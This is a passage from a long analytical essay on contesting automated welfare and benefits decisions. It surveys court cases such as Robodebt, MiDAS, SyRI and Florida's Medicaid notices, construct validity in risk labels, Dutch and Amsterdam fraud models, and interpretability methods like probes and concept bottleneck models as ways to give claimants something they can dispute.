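The state case, *Ledgerwood*, was about how the department had adopted RUGs. Agencies in Arkansas must announce a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, and the department's announcement had not mentioned the new method. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban in 2017 because the plaintiffs would probably win on that ground, and the trial court later made the ban permanent. An agency that loses on procedural grounds can often try again after correcting its procedure. The department responded to the ban with an emergency rule,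 and the trial judge held it in contempt. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed him because the emergency rule did not breach the express terms of his order.

Arkansas changed tools in 2019, but the disputes continued. The new system also uses an algorithm to assign people to tiers, based on their answers to a nurse's questions. Ginger Elder, who had received between 30 and 33 hours of care a week, lost all of it. Jacquelyn Dearmore lost some of her hours and sued, arguing that her notice was inadequate. In 2022 the federal appeals court ruled that officials could not use immunity to have her suit dismissed at that early stage, because the right to adequate notice was clearly established.

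In April 2026, the Supreme Court of North Dakota decided *Ferderer v. North Dakota Department of Health and Human Services* (reproduced by FindLaw) based on how a scoring rule had been adopted. The case concerned E.F., a three-year-old who has a feeding tube and needs full help with moving and communicating. Her father applied for a state payment for families who provide "extraordinary care". He answered a 44-question assessment, though only 22 of the questions applied at her age. A three-year-old could score up to 65 points and needed 33 to qualify. E.F. scored 17, and the department considered nothing else. Four of its staff had devised the assessment and its scoring internally.

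The majority held that the department could not use the score against her because it had never put the criteria through public notice and comment. The department had to adopt the substance of what the form measures as a rule, though not the form itself. The dissenting judge thought it had already done so, because a published rule defined extraordinary care and the assessment only measured it. In that judge's view, at most the 50 percent cut-off needed fixing. The dissent would be more persuasive if the department had let the family prove extraordinary care in some other way. But the hearing judge had treated the child's diagnosis as irrelevant to whether the care was extraordinary, so in practice the score alone decided it.

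### How Michigan turned a mismatch into fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers and treated a discrepancy as a sign of cheating. It sometimes created the discrepancy itself by spreading a person's wages evenly over a calendar quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages throughout the quarter.

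The agency sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked, asking among other things whether she had given false information on purpose. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could find fraud without human review. The notice accused her of intentionally misleading the agency but did not identify what she had done. She then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times as much, which the agency could collect from her wages and tax refunds.

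Fraud under Michigan law requires intent, and a difference between two records is not evidence of it. When the agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, it concluded that 93 percent were wrong. It still reversed about 44 percent of another group of about 31,000, in which staff had played some part.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded nearly $20,000 from Grant Bauserman. He protested and sent evidence, but the agency took his tax refunds anyway and only later declared its decision void. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. In a federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), an appeals court let due process claims against agency officials proceed.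 The court considered it clearly established that the state must give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their property.

Michigan had already lost a case about data matching. It had refused food assistance to Walter Barry and others because a database wrongly showed that they had outstanding felony warrants, and the law bars "fleeing felons" from benefits. Bellovin's *Contestability* summarises the 2016 appeal ruling as finding that the state had denied them due process and that computer output did not make the allegation true.

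### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a much longer period, up to a year. The welfare department divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

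A simplified example shows the mistake. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. Mia earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income and receives $500 in each of the remaining 13. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, so the department works out

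$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

At that income, her benefit would have been

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50,

and the department therefore claims that she owes

13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850.

She owes nothing. Averaging does no harm to someone with steady earnings, but people who move between work and benefits rarely have them.

In its early letters, the department told people that the two sets of records differed and asked them to confirm or correct the figures online. It did not make clear that it would use an average if they did not reply. To answer properly, Mia would have needed payslips that could be several years old. In effect, the department had asked her to disprove a debt without first establishing that she owed it.

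Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that the decision-maker had nothing that could show she owed the money. The concession meant that no judge had to decide a contested argument, but the reasoning applied to anyone whose debt was based on averaging alone. A class action followed, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement under which the government paid A$112 million in compensation, in addition to dropping or refunding about A$1.76 billion in debts it had claimed from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need new legislation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

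### A secret risk model and a score nobody could recompute

In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that could link 17 kinds of government records, covering matters such as work, tax, housing and debts. When a person's combined records matched a risk model, the ministry issued a report marking them as worth investigating. People flagged this way had not necessarily lost any money, and nobody had a duty to inform them. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and residents could be in its files without knowing they had anything to dispute.

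The government defended its secrecy by arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. It told the judges that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but they could not check this. They also could not check whether the system disadvantaged people because of their income or migration background. The judges held that a risk report significantly affected private life even if no investigation followed, and that the legislation did not contain enough safeguards to justify this effect. This reasoning would help someone like Pepita Ceelie, who kept her benefits. The government did not appeal the ruling.

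Teachers in Houston had a similar problem when their jobs were at stake. The school district rated them using statistical scores of how much their students' test results had improved, and a private company calculated these scores by a secret method. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they could not recompute their scores. The district could not recompute the scores either, and had never audited them. Because the method compared teachers with each other, correcting one teacher's score would also have changed other teachers' scores. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

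### Notices that left out the category

Florida has used the same mainframe for 35 years to decide Medicaid eligibility and produce termination notices, according to the state's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). In January 2026, after a six-day trial in *Chianne D. v. Harris*, a federal judge ruled that the notices "border on the incomprehensible" and violate due process. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers for the winning side, sets out the findings.

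Medicaid has several eligibility categories with different income limits, and Florida's notices used the heading "Medicaid" for more than one of them. The notices did not give the household size or income the state had used. One plaintiff, Kimber Taylor, had just had a baby. She and her son remained eligible whatever she earned, because the law protects newborns and women who have recently given birth. Her notice gave no reason, and the state's call centre told her she earned too much. The income figure would not have helped her, because it could have been accurate. She needed to know the category to discover that the state had applied an income test to people who were exempt from it.

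According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state argued that due process did not require notices to include individual facts or explain the law, because the public is presumed to know the law and recipients could ask for more information. The judge found that the call centre blocked 54 percent of calls and gave wildly inaccurate information to those who got through. In her view, the state could not leave people to obtain an adequate notice for themselves.

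She ordered the state to name the person's household size, countable income, eligibility category and income limit in each notice, and to explain any change of category. Until the state does so, it may not end coverage for people in the affected groups because of income. According to the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*, the appeals court refused to suspend her order and scheduled argument for 12 August 2026. The class has nearly 500,000 members.

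A person who receives a bad notice may still have no remedy. Gillian Filyaw lost her Medicaid coverage in Nebraska after receiving a notice that her income was too high. The notice gave no clear or specific explanation, according to Liberty Justice Center's *Filyaw v. Corsi*. A federal appeals court dismissed her suit in August 2025 without deciding whether the notice was adequate, ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports. States are generally immune from such suits unless the violation is continuing, and the court considered the one she alleged to be over. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026. The same appeals court had let Elder's case proceed because Arkansas would assess her again every year by the same method. A person who loses coverage once may therefore have a weaker federal claim than someone whose hours an agency recalculates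 every year.

Agencies also win when they disclose the pattern and it supports the accusation. Justia's *Public Benefits Opinion Summaries* includes the case of Brothers Market, a small Los Angeles shop that the government barred from accepting food benefits. Officials had found hundreds of unusually large purchases over six months and nearly 200 that used up a household's monthly benefits in one day. They inspected the shop and sent the owner a charge letter. He offered general explanations, affidavits and receipts, but the judges found that these did not account for the flagged transactions. There was no direct evidence that he had exchanged benefits for cash, but the suspicious pattern was enough because he had a chance to answer it and did not do so convincingly.

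### The defects, and what changes with a learned model

| Defect | Where it appeared | What the affected person could not do |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligible reason | Idaho, Arkansas, Michigan, Florida | Tell which fact, answer or category to dispute |
| No way to check the inputs or the calculation | Idaho's scoring booklet, SyRI, Houston | Find a mistake or prove it to a reviewer |
| No valid basis for the category | MiDAS, Robodebt, Idaho's budget tool | Rely on the category to reflect the truth or her needs |
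| No lawful adoption of the rule | Arkansas, North Dakota | Comment on the rule beforehand or look it up afterwards |

The duty to give reasons also applies to learned models, because it depends on what the person needs in order to respond, not on the technology. The form of the reasons may have to change, however. Idaho could have listed how much each of K.C.'s answers changed her budget, because its tool added up separate amounts. Rotterdam's decision trees don't allow such a list, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. An agency can still report how changing particular answers would have altered the result, but it has to choose which changes to report. Lawfare acknowledges that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contesting a decision, and recommends that agencies not use those techniques on individuals.

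Checking the recorded facts is much the same for a formula and a learned model. To let someone check the calculation, the agency must keep the exact version it used. The workshop report behind Lawfare's recommendations therefore calls for version control, records of the model's parameters, and systems that give the same output for the same inputs when someone brings a challenge. Idaho's 2011 revision shows what can otherwise go wrong, since a person's budget could fall while her needs stayed the same. Retraining a model can do the same to thousands of people without any official deciding to treat them differently.

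Arguments about validity change the most when a learned model assigns the category. MiDAS and Robodebt produced claims that a person had committed fraud or owed money, which payslips could refute. A learned model usually produces a probability. A claimant can prove that she did nothing wrong without proving that the label "likely fraud" was mistaken, since some people in any high-risk group are innocent. To challenge the category itself, she needs evidence about many other people. The Idaho case is the nearest precedent, because the state had used statistical software and past cases to build its tool, although people had named every variable. Judge Winmill examined the discarded records, the underrepresented region and the lack of testing. Rotterdam would have had difficulty under the same scrutiny, because its training data contained far too few young people. But Winmill's ruling came from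 a single trial court, and Idaho had conceded that the tool would fail a substantial minority.

The requirement to adopt rules publicly is the hardest to apply to a learned model. North Dakota's judges said the department must adopt its criteria, but not the form. Nobody writes down the criteria in a learned model, so an agency has nothing to adopt except the model itself. It could publish the model's inputs, training label and cut-off for comment, but none of the courts had to decide whether that would be enough. The North Dakota majority also objected that the department could change its unpublished assessment whenever it liked, and the same objection applies to routine retraining.

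An agency that uses a model only to select people for investigation has a further defence. North Dakota exempts investigation guidelines from the rule-making process if disclosing them would help lawbreakers avoid detection. The department could not rely on this exemption because it used its assessment to decide eligibility, not to investigate anyone. A fraud model like Rotterdam's would fit the exemption better.

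## Listing the categories and testing what they measure

Although nobody writes down the criteria in a learned model, an agency can list the categories that the model uses or produces and test whether each one measures what its name suggests. Claimants can use the list to see which categories they could dispute, and the agency can use it to catch a bad category before investigating anyone.

### Compiling the inventory

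Each entry should record where the category comes from, how the agency defines it, who is in it and what follows from being in it. From 2012 to 2023, for example, the Dutch education agency DUO gave risk scores to students who received a grant for living away from their parents, and used the scores to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to make an inventory of it. This case is easier than Rotterdam's because officials wrote DUO's scoring rules, and none were learned from data.

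The first category to list is the outcome the system is meant to predict, which in a learned model is the training label. At DUO it was an "undue" grant, meaning one paid to a student who did not live at the registered address. The entry should record who established this in past cases, and for how many people. The audit covered 298,882 students from two years, and DUO had manually reviewed 3,179 of them, so nobody knew which of the other 99 percent belonged in the category.

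The next entries are the inputs, which for DUO were the student's type of education, her age and the distance between her address and her parents'. Distance is a derived variable, meaning one calculated from other records. Software worked it out from postal codes and then sorted it into bands. Derived variables need entries of their own because correct facts can produce a wrong result. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give an example from Britain's Universal Credit, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit, although both payments were recorded correctly.

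A derived category can also contain a social norm that nobody has defined. Denmark's benefits agency looks for "unusual" living arrangements as a sign of fraud. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reports that agency officials said an address with "far too many residents" for its size would count. The law does not define "unusual", and migrant families in Denmark more often live with several generations in one home. To write a definition, the agency would have had to decide how many residents are too many, and for whom.

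The list should also include missing information. In 2014, DUO put 34,050 students in an "unknown" category, in some cases because it could not tell how far away their parents lived, and gave them low priority for checks. In Rotterdam, a gap in the records put people at a disadvantage. Lighthouse Reports found that the language code 0, which the city could not explain, was over-represented in the high-risk group.

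Bands and thresholds are easier to list. DUO's scores ran from 0 to 180, and a score of 60 or more meant "high risk". The entry should also include who chose 60 and why, since a student who scores 58 may differ from one who scores 62 only in being slightly older.

### Groups that appear when one compares whom the system flags

The hardest categories to list are groups that no one has named. Some appear only in a model's internal representations, but an auditor can find others by comparing whom the system flags. Holstege and colleagues did this without using data on ethnicity. Their software starts with all the students in one group. It finds the group in which the flags vary most, splits it in two according to the students' characteristics, and repeats this until another split would make the groups too small. The researchers formed the groups using 80 percent of the data and used the other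 20 percent to check that the differences between groups were not due to chance.

The software divided the 214,599 students who had a score in 2014 into three groups. One contained only university students, who typically lived far from their parents, and DUO's system rated 3 percent of them as high risk. It gave that rating to 19 percent of the largest group, where higher professional education was common, and to 50 percent of the third group, whose 35,042 students were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The third group made up 16 percent of the students but about two-fifths of those rated high risk.

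The auditors then used official statistics to estimate how many students in each group had a migration background from outside Europe. The estimates were 10, 17 and 41 percent, in the same order. DUO's rules did not mention origin, and the pattern went unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the responsible minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

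| Entry | Where it comes from | Definition | Who was in it in 2014 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undue grant | Outcome, established by DUO's reviews | The student does not live at the registered address | Known only for the few students reviewed | No entitlement to the grant |
| Vocational education | Input | Enrolment at one of two vocational levels | Vocational students with the grant | A higher score |
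| Distance to parents | Derived from two postal codes | Nine bands, from 0 km to "unknown" | Every student with the grant | A higher score for living closer |
| Unknown risk | Band | A score of 0 | 34,050 students | Low priority for checks |
| High risk | Band | A score of 60 to 180 | About a fifth of students with a score | A greater chance of investigation |
| Students, often vocational, living near their parents | Found by the auditors | The group with the highest share of "high risk" ratings | 35,042 students | A "high risk" rating for half of them |

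The last entry is the only one DUO never used. It is the auditors' description of a pattern, and they could have drawn the boundary elsewhere with other settings. The smallest group size they tried was 5,000, so their method would have missed a group of a few hundred students whom the rules treated badly. A gap in flagging rates also does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because an agency can justify indirect discrimination under EU law if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The entry gives a student a reason to demand that justification, and she could not have found that reason in her own file.

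A person also has to know which of the listed categories apply to her. Auditors in Rotterdam found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Publishing a list of categories would not have solved this unless the city also told each person which ones she was in.

### Whether a label measures what its name says

Once a category is on the list, someone has to ask what it measures. Social scientists have long faced this problem because many of the things they study, such as intelligence or social class, can't be observed directly. They call these things constructs, and they measure a construct by choosing something observable and making assumptions about how the two are related. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms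 attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

The standard example comes from American health care, where insurers and hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses. A widely used model selected patients by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker on average than white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

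The disparity arose because the model was trained to predict costs. People who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily, and in the United States Black patients more often have that trouble. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. A patient who missed out could have found that her records were correct and her predicted costs accurate, so her only good argument would have been that cost is a poor proxy for need.

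The label "fraud" has a similar weakness, because three different facts can hide behind it: that an agency investigated someone, that it found something wrong, and that the person meant to deceive. Let x stand for a person's recorded features. Let s be 1 if the agency investigated her, y be 1 if she broke a rule, and d be 1 if she did so on purpose. The name "likely fraud" promises an estimate of

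P(d = 1 | x),

the probability that someone with these features is a deliberate cheat. Even if investigators never make a mistake, a model that learns from past investigations estimates

P(y = 1 | x, s = 1),

the probability that someone with these features broke a rule, given that the agency had chosen to investigate her.

Suppose that 20 percent of women and 20 percent of men on a benefit have broken a reporting rule, and that one breach in ten is deliberate. The agency investigates 100 women after anonymous tips and finds 50 breaches, because informants often know something. It also investigates 100 men chosen at random and finds 20. The training data labels every breach as fraud, so it shows a fraud rate of 50 percent for women and 20 percent for men. A model trained on it rates women as riskier, even though both groups break the rule at the same rate. About seven of the 70 people labelled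 as fraudsters broke the rule deliberately.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that something like this happened in Rotterdam, where the training cases came from random samples but also from anonymous tips, themed investigations and the risk model itself. The journalists could not establish which groups were affected, because the city did not give them the labels. Training only on random samples would remove the distortion from selection, but honest mistakes would still be labelled as fraud.

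Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which can serve as a checklist. Rotterdam's label has face validity, meaning it looks plausible, because past breaches are a sensible place to look for fraud. It does poorly on content validity, which requires a measurement to cover the whole construct and nothing else, because it includes late paperwork and leaves out every fraud investigators missed. Convergent validity is agreement with another measurement people already have reason to trust. To test it, the city could have asked lawyers to reread a sample of files and mark those in which they could prove intent, then compared their marks with the label.

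A measurement lacks discriminant validity when it picks up something other than the construct. When the journalists switched everyone in Rotterdam's data from good Dutch to poor Dutch, the model flagged people 2.22 times as often. This may be because people who struggle with Dutch make more mistakes on Dutch forms, in which case the model had partly learned to detect confusion. The experiment doesn't show whether this is true, but the city could have checked what kinds of breaches these people had committed.

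Predictive validity is whether the measurement predicts facts that weren't used to build it, such as whether a court later found intent. Hypothesis validity is whether the measurement behaves as one's theory implies it should. For example, if high scores mostly reflect honest mistakes, offering help with the forms should reduce breaches among high scorers, but would do little to stop deliberate cheats. Finally, consequential validity covers what happens when people act on the measurement. In Rotterdam, this could include a home visit in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

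A measurement should first be reliable, which means it gives a similar answer when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70 percent of the variables stayed the same between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. Running the same people's data through both versions would have shown how many moved into or out of "high risk" although their lives had not changed.

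Validity is a matter of degree, so a claimant does not have to show that a label is worthless to contest it. Rotterdam's label may have been good enough for deciding which people to send a letter asking them to check their details, but an accusation of fraud needs much better evidence. Huang and Grote count validating the construct as part of justifying the model, so the developer has to do it, not the claimant. The claimant can still ask for the results, and an agency that has none is poorly placed to use the label against her.

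### Nationality and its substitutes

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved an easily understood category: whether a parent was a Dutch national. The national government used it as an input to a risk model that helped choose which parents to investigate. Parents without Dutch nationality could be fully entitled to the benefit, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model flagged them more often, and that it adapted to experience without meaningful human oversight. If officials investigate more people in a group, they find more errors there, and a model that learns from those findings will keep flagging people in that group.

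Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations of fraud over six years, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. The model was not to blame for all of this. Officials also had other ways of selecting parents, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. But an inventory of the model's categories would have listed "non-Dutch" near the top, and the consequences recorded beside it would have been hard to defend.

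Rotterdam's model had no field for nationality or ethnicity, but it had about 20 variables concerning language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin, and Rotterdam eventually accepted that these variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Combining categories made the differences larger. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the features of a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when they gave everyone the features of a single Dutch man.

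The city could have discovered much of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether groups defined by gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth, but the city never ran it. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining the model's categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system closely would have exposed the biases before the model went into use. That is plausible for language and motherhood, which have long histories in welfare offices, but less so for a combination of nine answers in a decision tree, which has no history to examine.

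### Amsterdam's test of a more careful model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The designers gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. They chose a type of model that people can inspect relatively easily. They also called the label "investigation-worthy" rather than "fraud", which was more accurate. But the label still recorded a judgement by city staff, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

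The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on recent applications, which staff then reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the results shows that whether the model was fair depended on how fairness was measured. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the first version flagged 530, and 177 of these flags were wrong. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, and 137 were wrong. A non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to face a needless investigation. Among flagged applicants, however, the flag was wrong for about 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch. When the share of applications that warrant investigation differs between two groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

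Amsterdam decided that needless investigations mattered more and set out to spread them evenly. It changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. In tests, most of the gap between the two groups disappeared.

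The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged, and nobody has explained why. The model may have flagged too many people partly because more than half its training cases were "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off than the 0.56 the city used could have corrected that.

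Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Yet *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, was updated in September 2025 and still claimed that the model could judge applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally. An inventory needs to include the date of each test result and a new entry whenever a later test contradicts an earlier one.

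### Categories as choices

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that every category favours some point of view and neglects another, and that people stop noticing the choice once it is part of forms and filing systems. They studied classifications ranging from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, where officials could assign members of one family to different races, which decided where each of them could live. Amsterdam's difficulties began with a choice of this sort. The label "unusual household" treats one kind of family as normal, and once it is a column in a database, it looks like a fact about the people who live at an address.

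The philosopher Ian Hacking also described a "looping effect", in which people change their behaviour in response to a category, and the category then has to change to fit them. A benefit recipient who learns that a crowded address looks suspicious might refuse to take in a relative, or stop registering the people who live with her. The model would then learn from records that its own category had altered. The loop in the childcare model could run without any parent changing her behaviour, because it only required officials to keep looking in the same place. Random investigations can reveal the officials' loop, but they cannot show how people would have lived if the category had never existed.

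If categories are choices, it also matters which ones people consider fair. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat asked a representative sample of Americans what information lenders and car insurers should be allowed to use. Respondents distinguished sharply between types of data even after learning that all of them predicted loan defaults or insurance claims. They wanted to see a logical connection between the data and the outcome, and they objected to categories that grouped together people who differed morally. By that standard, "likely fraud" is a bad category because it puts a person who forgot a form together with one who lied. A pattern can be real even if nobody sees the logic in it, so public opinion can't settle whether a category is valid. But a claimant who objects that a category makes no sense has a complaint many people share, and the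 agency should have an answer.

Defenders of these models reply that any administration has to classify people. A city that can't investigate everyone must choose whom to investigate, and caseworkers have categories in their heads that no one can list. Amsterdam's figures support this reply. The city found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. No one had tried to correct this systematically, whereas the city had tested the model, adjusted it and tested it again.

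Amnesty International rejects the comparison and wants governments to ban risk profiling in welfare, migration and law enforcement. It argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so testing cannot make the prediction valid. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, objected that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify running every applicant through an algorithm.

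Amnesty's argument is strong against labels that claim to detect intent. It is weaker against labels that claim less, such as "the payment did not match the person's circumstances", which investigators can check in a random sample. The defenders are right that prediction can be tested, but if the test uses the judgements of biased investigators as the outcome, a model can score well by reproducing them. Random selection requires no prediction, but it leads to more investigations that find nothing. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers instead. It promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

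## Surfacing internal representations in terms a person can dispute

Comparing whom a system flags can reveal a group nobody named, as it did at DUO. But some learned categories exist only in the numbers a model computes between reading a person's file and producing a score. A neural network repeatedly multiplies and adds to turn the file into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, none of which need mean anything on its own. Researchers have four main ways of naming what such a list represents, and each would give an affected person something different to dispute.

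### Four ways to name what a model represents

Suppose a benefits agency scores claims with a neural network, and let h be the list of numbers that the network computes for one claim. A linear probe is a small second model that reads one named property from h. To build a probe for "irregular income", researchers collect claims for which they know the answer, record h for each, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

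p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 when the income is irregular and close to 0 when it is not. The expression w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results, and σ converts any total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If h were just the two numbers 2 and −1, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1 and the probability 0.73. The agency could then tell the claimant that its network probably represents her income as irregular. She could answer with her payslips, but the probe would not show whether irregular income had affected her score.

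Most probing research concerns language and image models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) applies probing to a network for tabular data (rows and columns, such as a lender's records) and finds evidence of structured internal computation there too.

A concept activation vector connects a property to the decision. Researchers take examples of a concept and a random set of other cases, fit a linear classifier that separates the two, and keep the direction v that points towards the concept. If g(h) is the network's score for refusing a loan, then

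S = ∇g(h) · v

is the rate at which that score rises when h moves slightly towards the concept. The usual summary, the TCAV score, is the share of people in a group, such as refused applicants, for whom S is positive. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) applies TCAV to a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, using "male" and "female" as the concepts. If a lender's network had a TCAV score of 0.9 for "female" among refused applicants, moving the internal representation h towards "female" would push nine in ten of them further towards refusal. That would support a discrimination complaint, but it would not prove that any particular applicant would have got the loan as a man.

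Probes and concept vectors find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of names in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each h from a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the size of the z values, which makes most of them zero for any one person. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after training by looking at the cases where its z is large.

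*XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a network for tabular data, so that the prediction is a weighted sum of features. On a public set of 1,000 credit cases, the network learned 57 features, and an average of 19 were active in each decision. Software searched for a rule describing the people who strongly activate each feature. One rule, from income data, describes unmarried people aged 34 or under whose education is below a certain level. A lender could send an applicant the rules for the features active in her decision, with the weight of each.

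A concept bottleneck model has the names built in. One part, g, predicts a set of named concepts from the file x, and the other part, f, decides from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

Suppose the agency's model has three concepts and gives one claimant 0.9 for irregular income, 0.7 for an undeclared household member and 0.4 for incomplete papers. It weights them by 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5, starts from −2, and flags a claim when the probability exceeds 0.5. Her score is

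−2 + 1.5 × 0.9 + 2.0 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.95,

which σ converts into a probability of 0.72, so the model flags her. She then proves that nobody else lives at her address. As *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the correction step, a user resets the wrongly predicted concept and the second part of the model runs again with the new value. With the household member at 0, the score falls by 1.4 to −0.45 and the probability to 0.39, and the flag disappears. She did not have to understand the network to achieve this, only to recognise a false statement about her home.

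### Five tests

The name a researcher gives to a model's internal representation can be wrong, or accurate but irrelevant. An agency should know how the category performs on five tests before putting the name in a notice.

| Test | What happens to the affected person if the category fails |
|---|---|
| The name fits new cases | She argues about a label that does not describe her |
| Changing the category changes the decision | She wins an argument about something that had no effect |
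| The named categories account for most of the decision | She corrects the named part, and an unnamed part keeps the decision in place |
| The category survives retraining | She prepares her case, and the category no longer exists when someone hears it |
| A layperson can use it to spot an error | She has the information but cannot do anything with it |

### Whether the name fits new cases

A probe can learn something that only correlates with the property it is named after. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict a writer's language proficiency from the internal representations of language models. On texts like those used in training, the probes' agreement with the true grades averaged 0.587, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On collections of texts from elsewhere, performance fell by 37.9 percent. The paper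 attributes this drop to the probes having partly learned which languages and topics went with high grades. Rotterdam's caseworkers recorded how well people spoke Dutch, but an agency might instead have a model infer this from people's letters. The model might then put people in a "poor Dutch" category because of the topics they wrote about.

A probe's name can also mislead when an innocent case superficially resembles a guilty one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests to a chatbot. On an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. A probe for deception could also wrongly flag a claimant who writes at length about fraud because somebody has accused her of it. The paper also found that a cut-off chosen on one dataset does not suit another, so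 an agency would have to measure the probe's false alarms on the letters it receives.

The rules that Elhadri and colleagues extracted often miss much of the group they are supposed to describe. In the income data, 978 people strongly activated a feature whose rule was female, aged 18 or under, and working 24 hours a week or less. Only 236 of them, or 24 percent, fitted that rule. The best rules covered 82 percent of their groups. The researchers required everyone who fits a rule to belong to the group, but did not require everyone in the group to fit the rule. A fifty-year-old woman could therefore be in this group, and proving her age would not remove her from it.

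### Whether changing the category changes the decision

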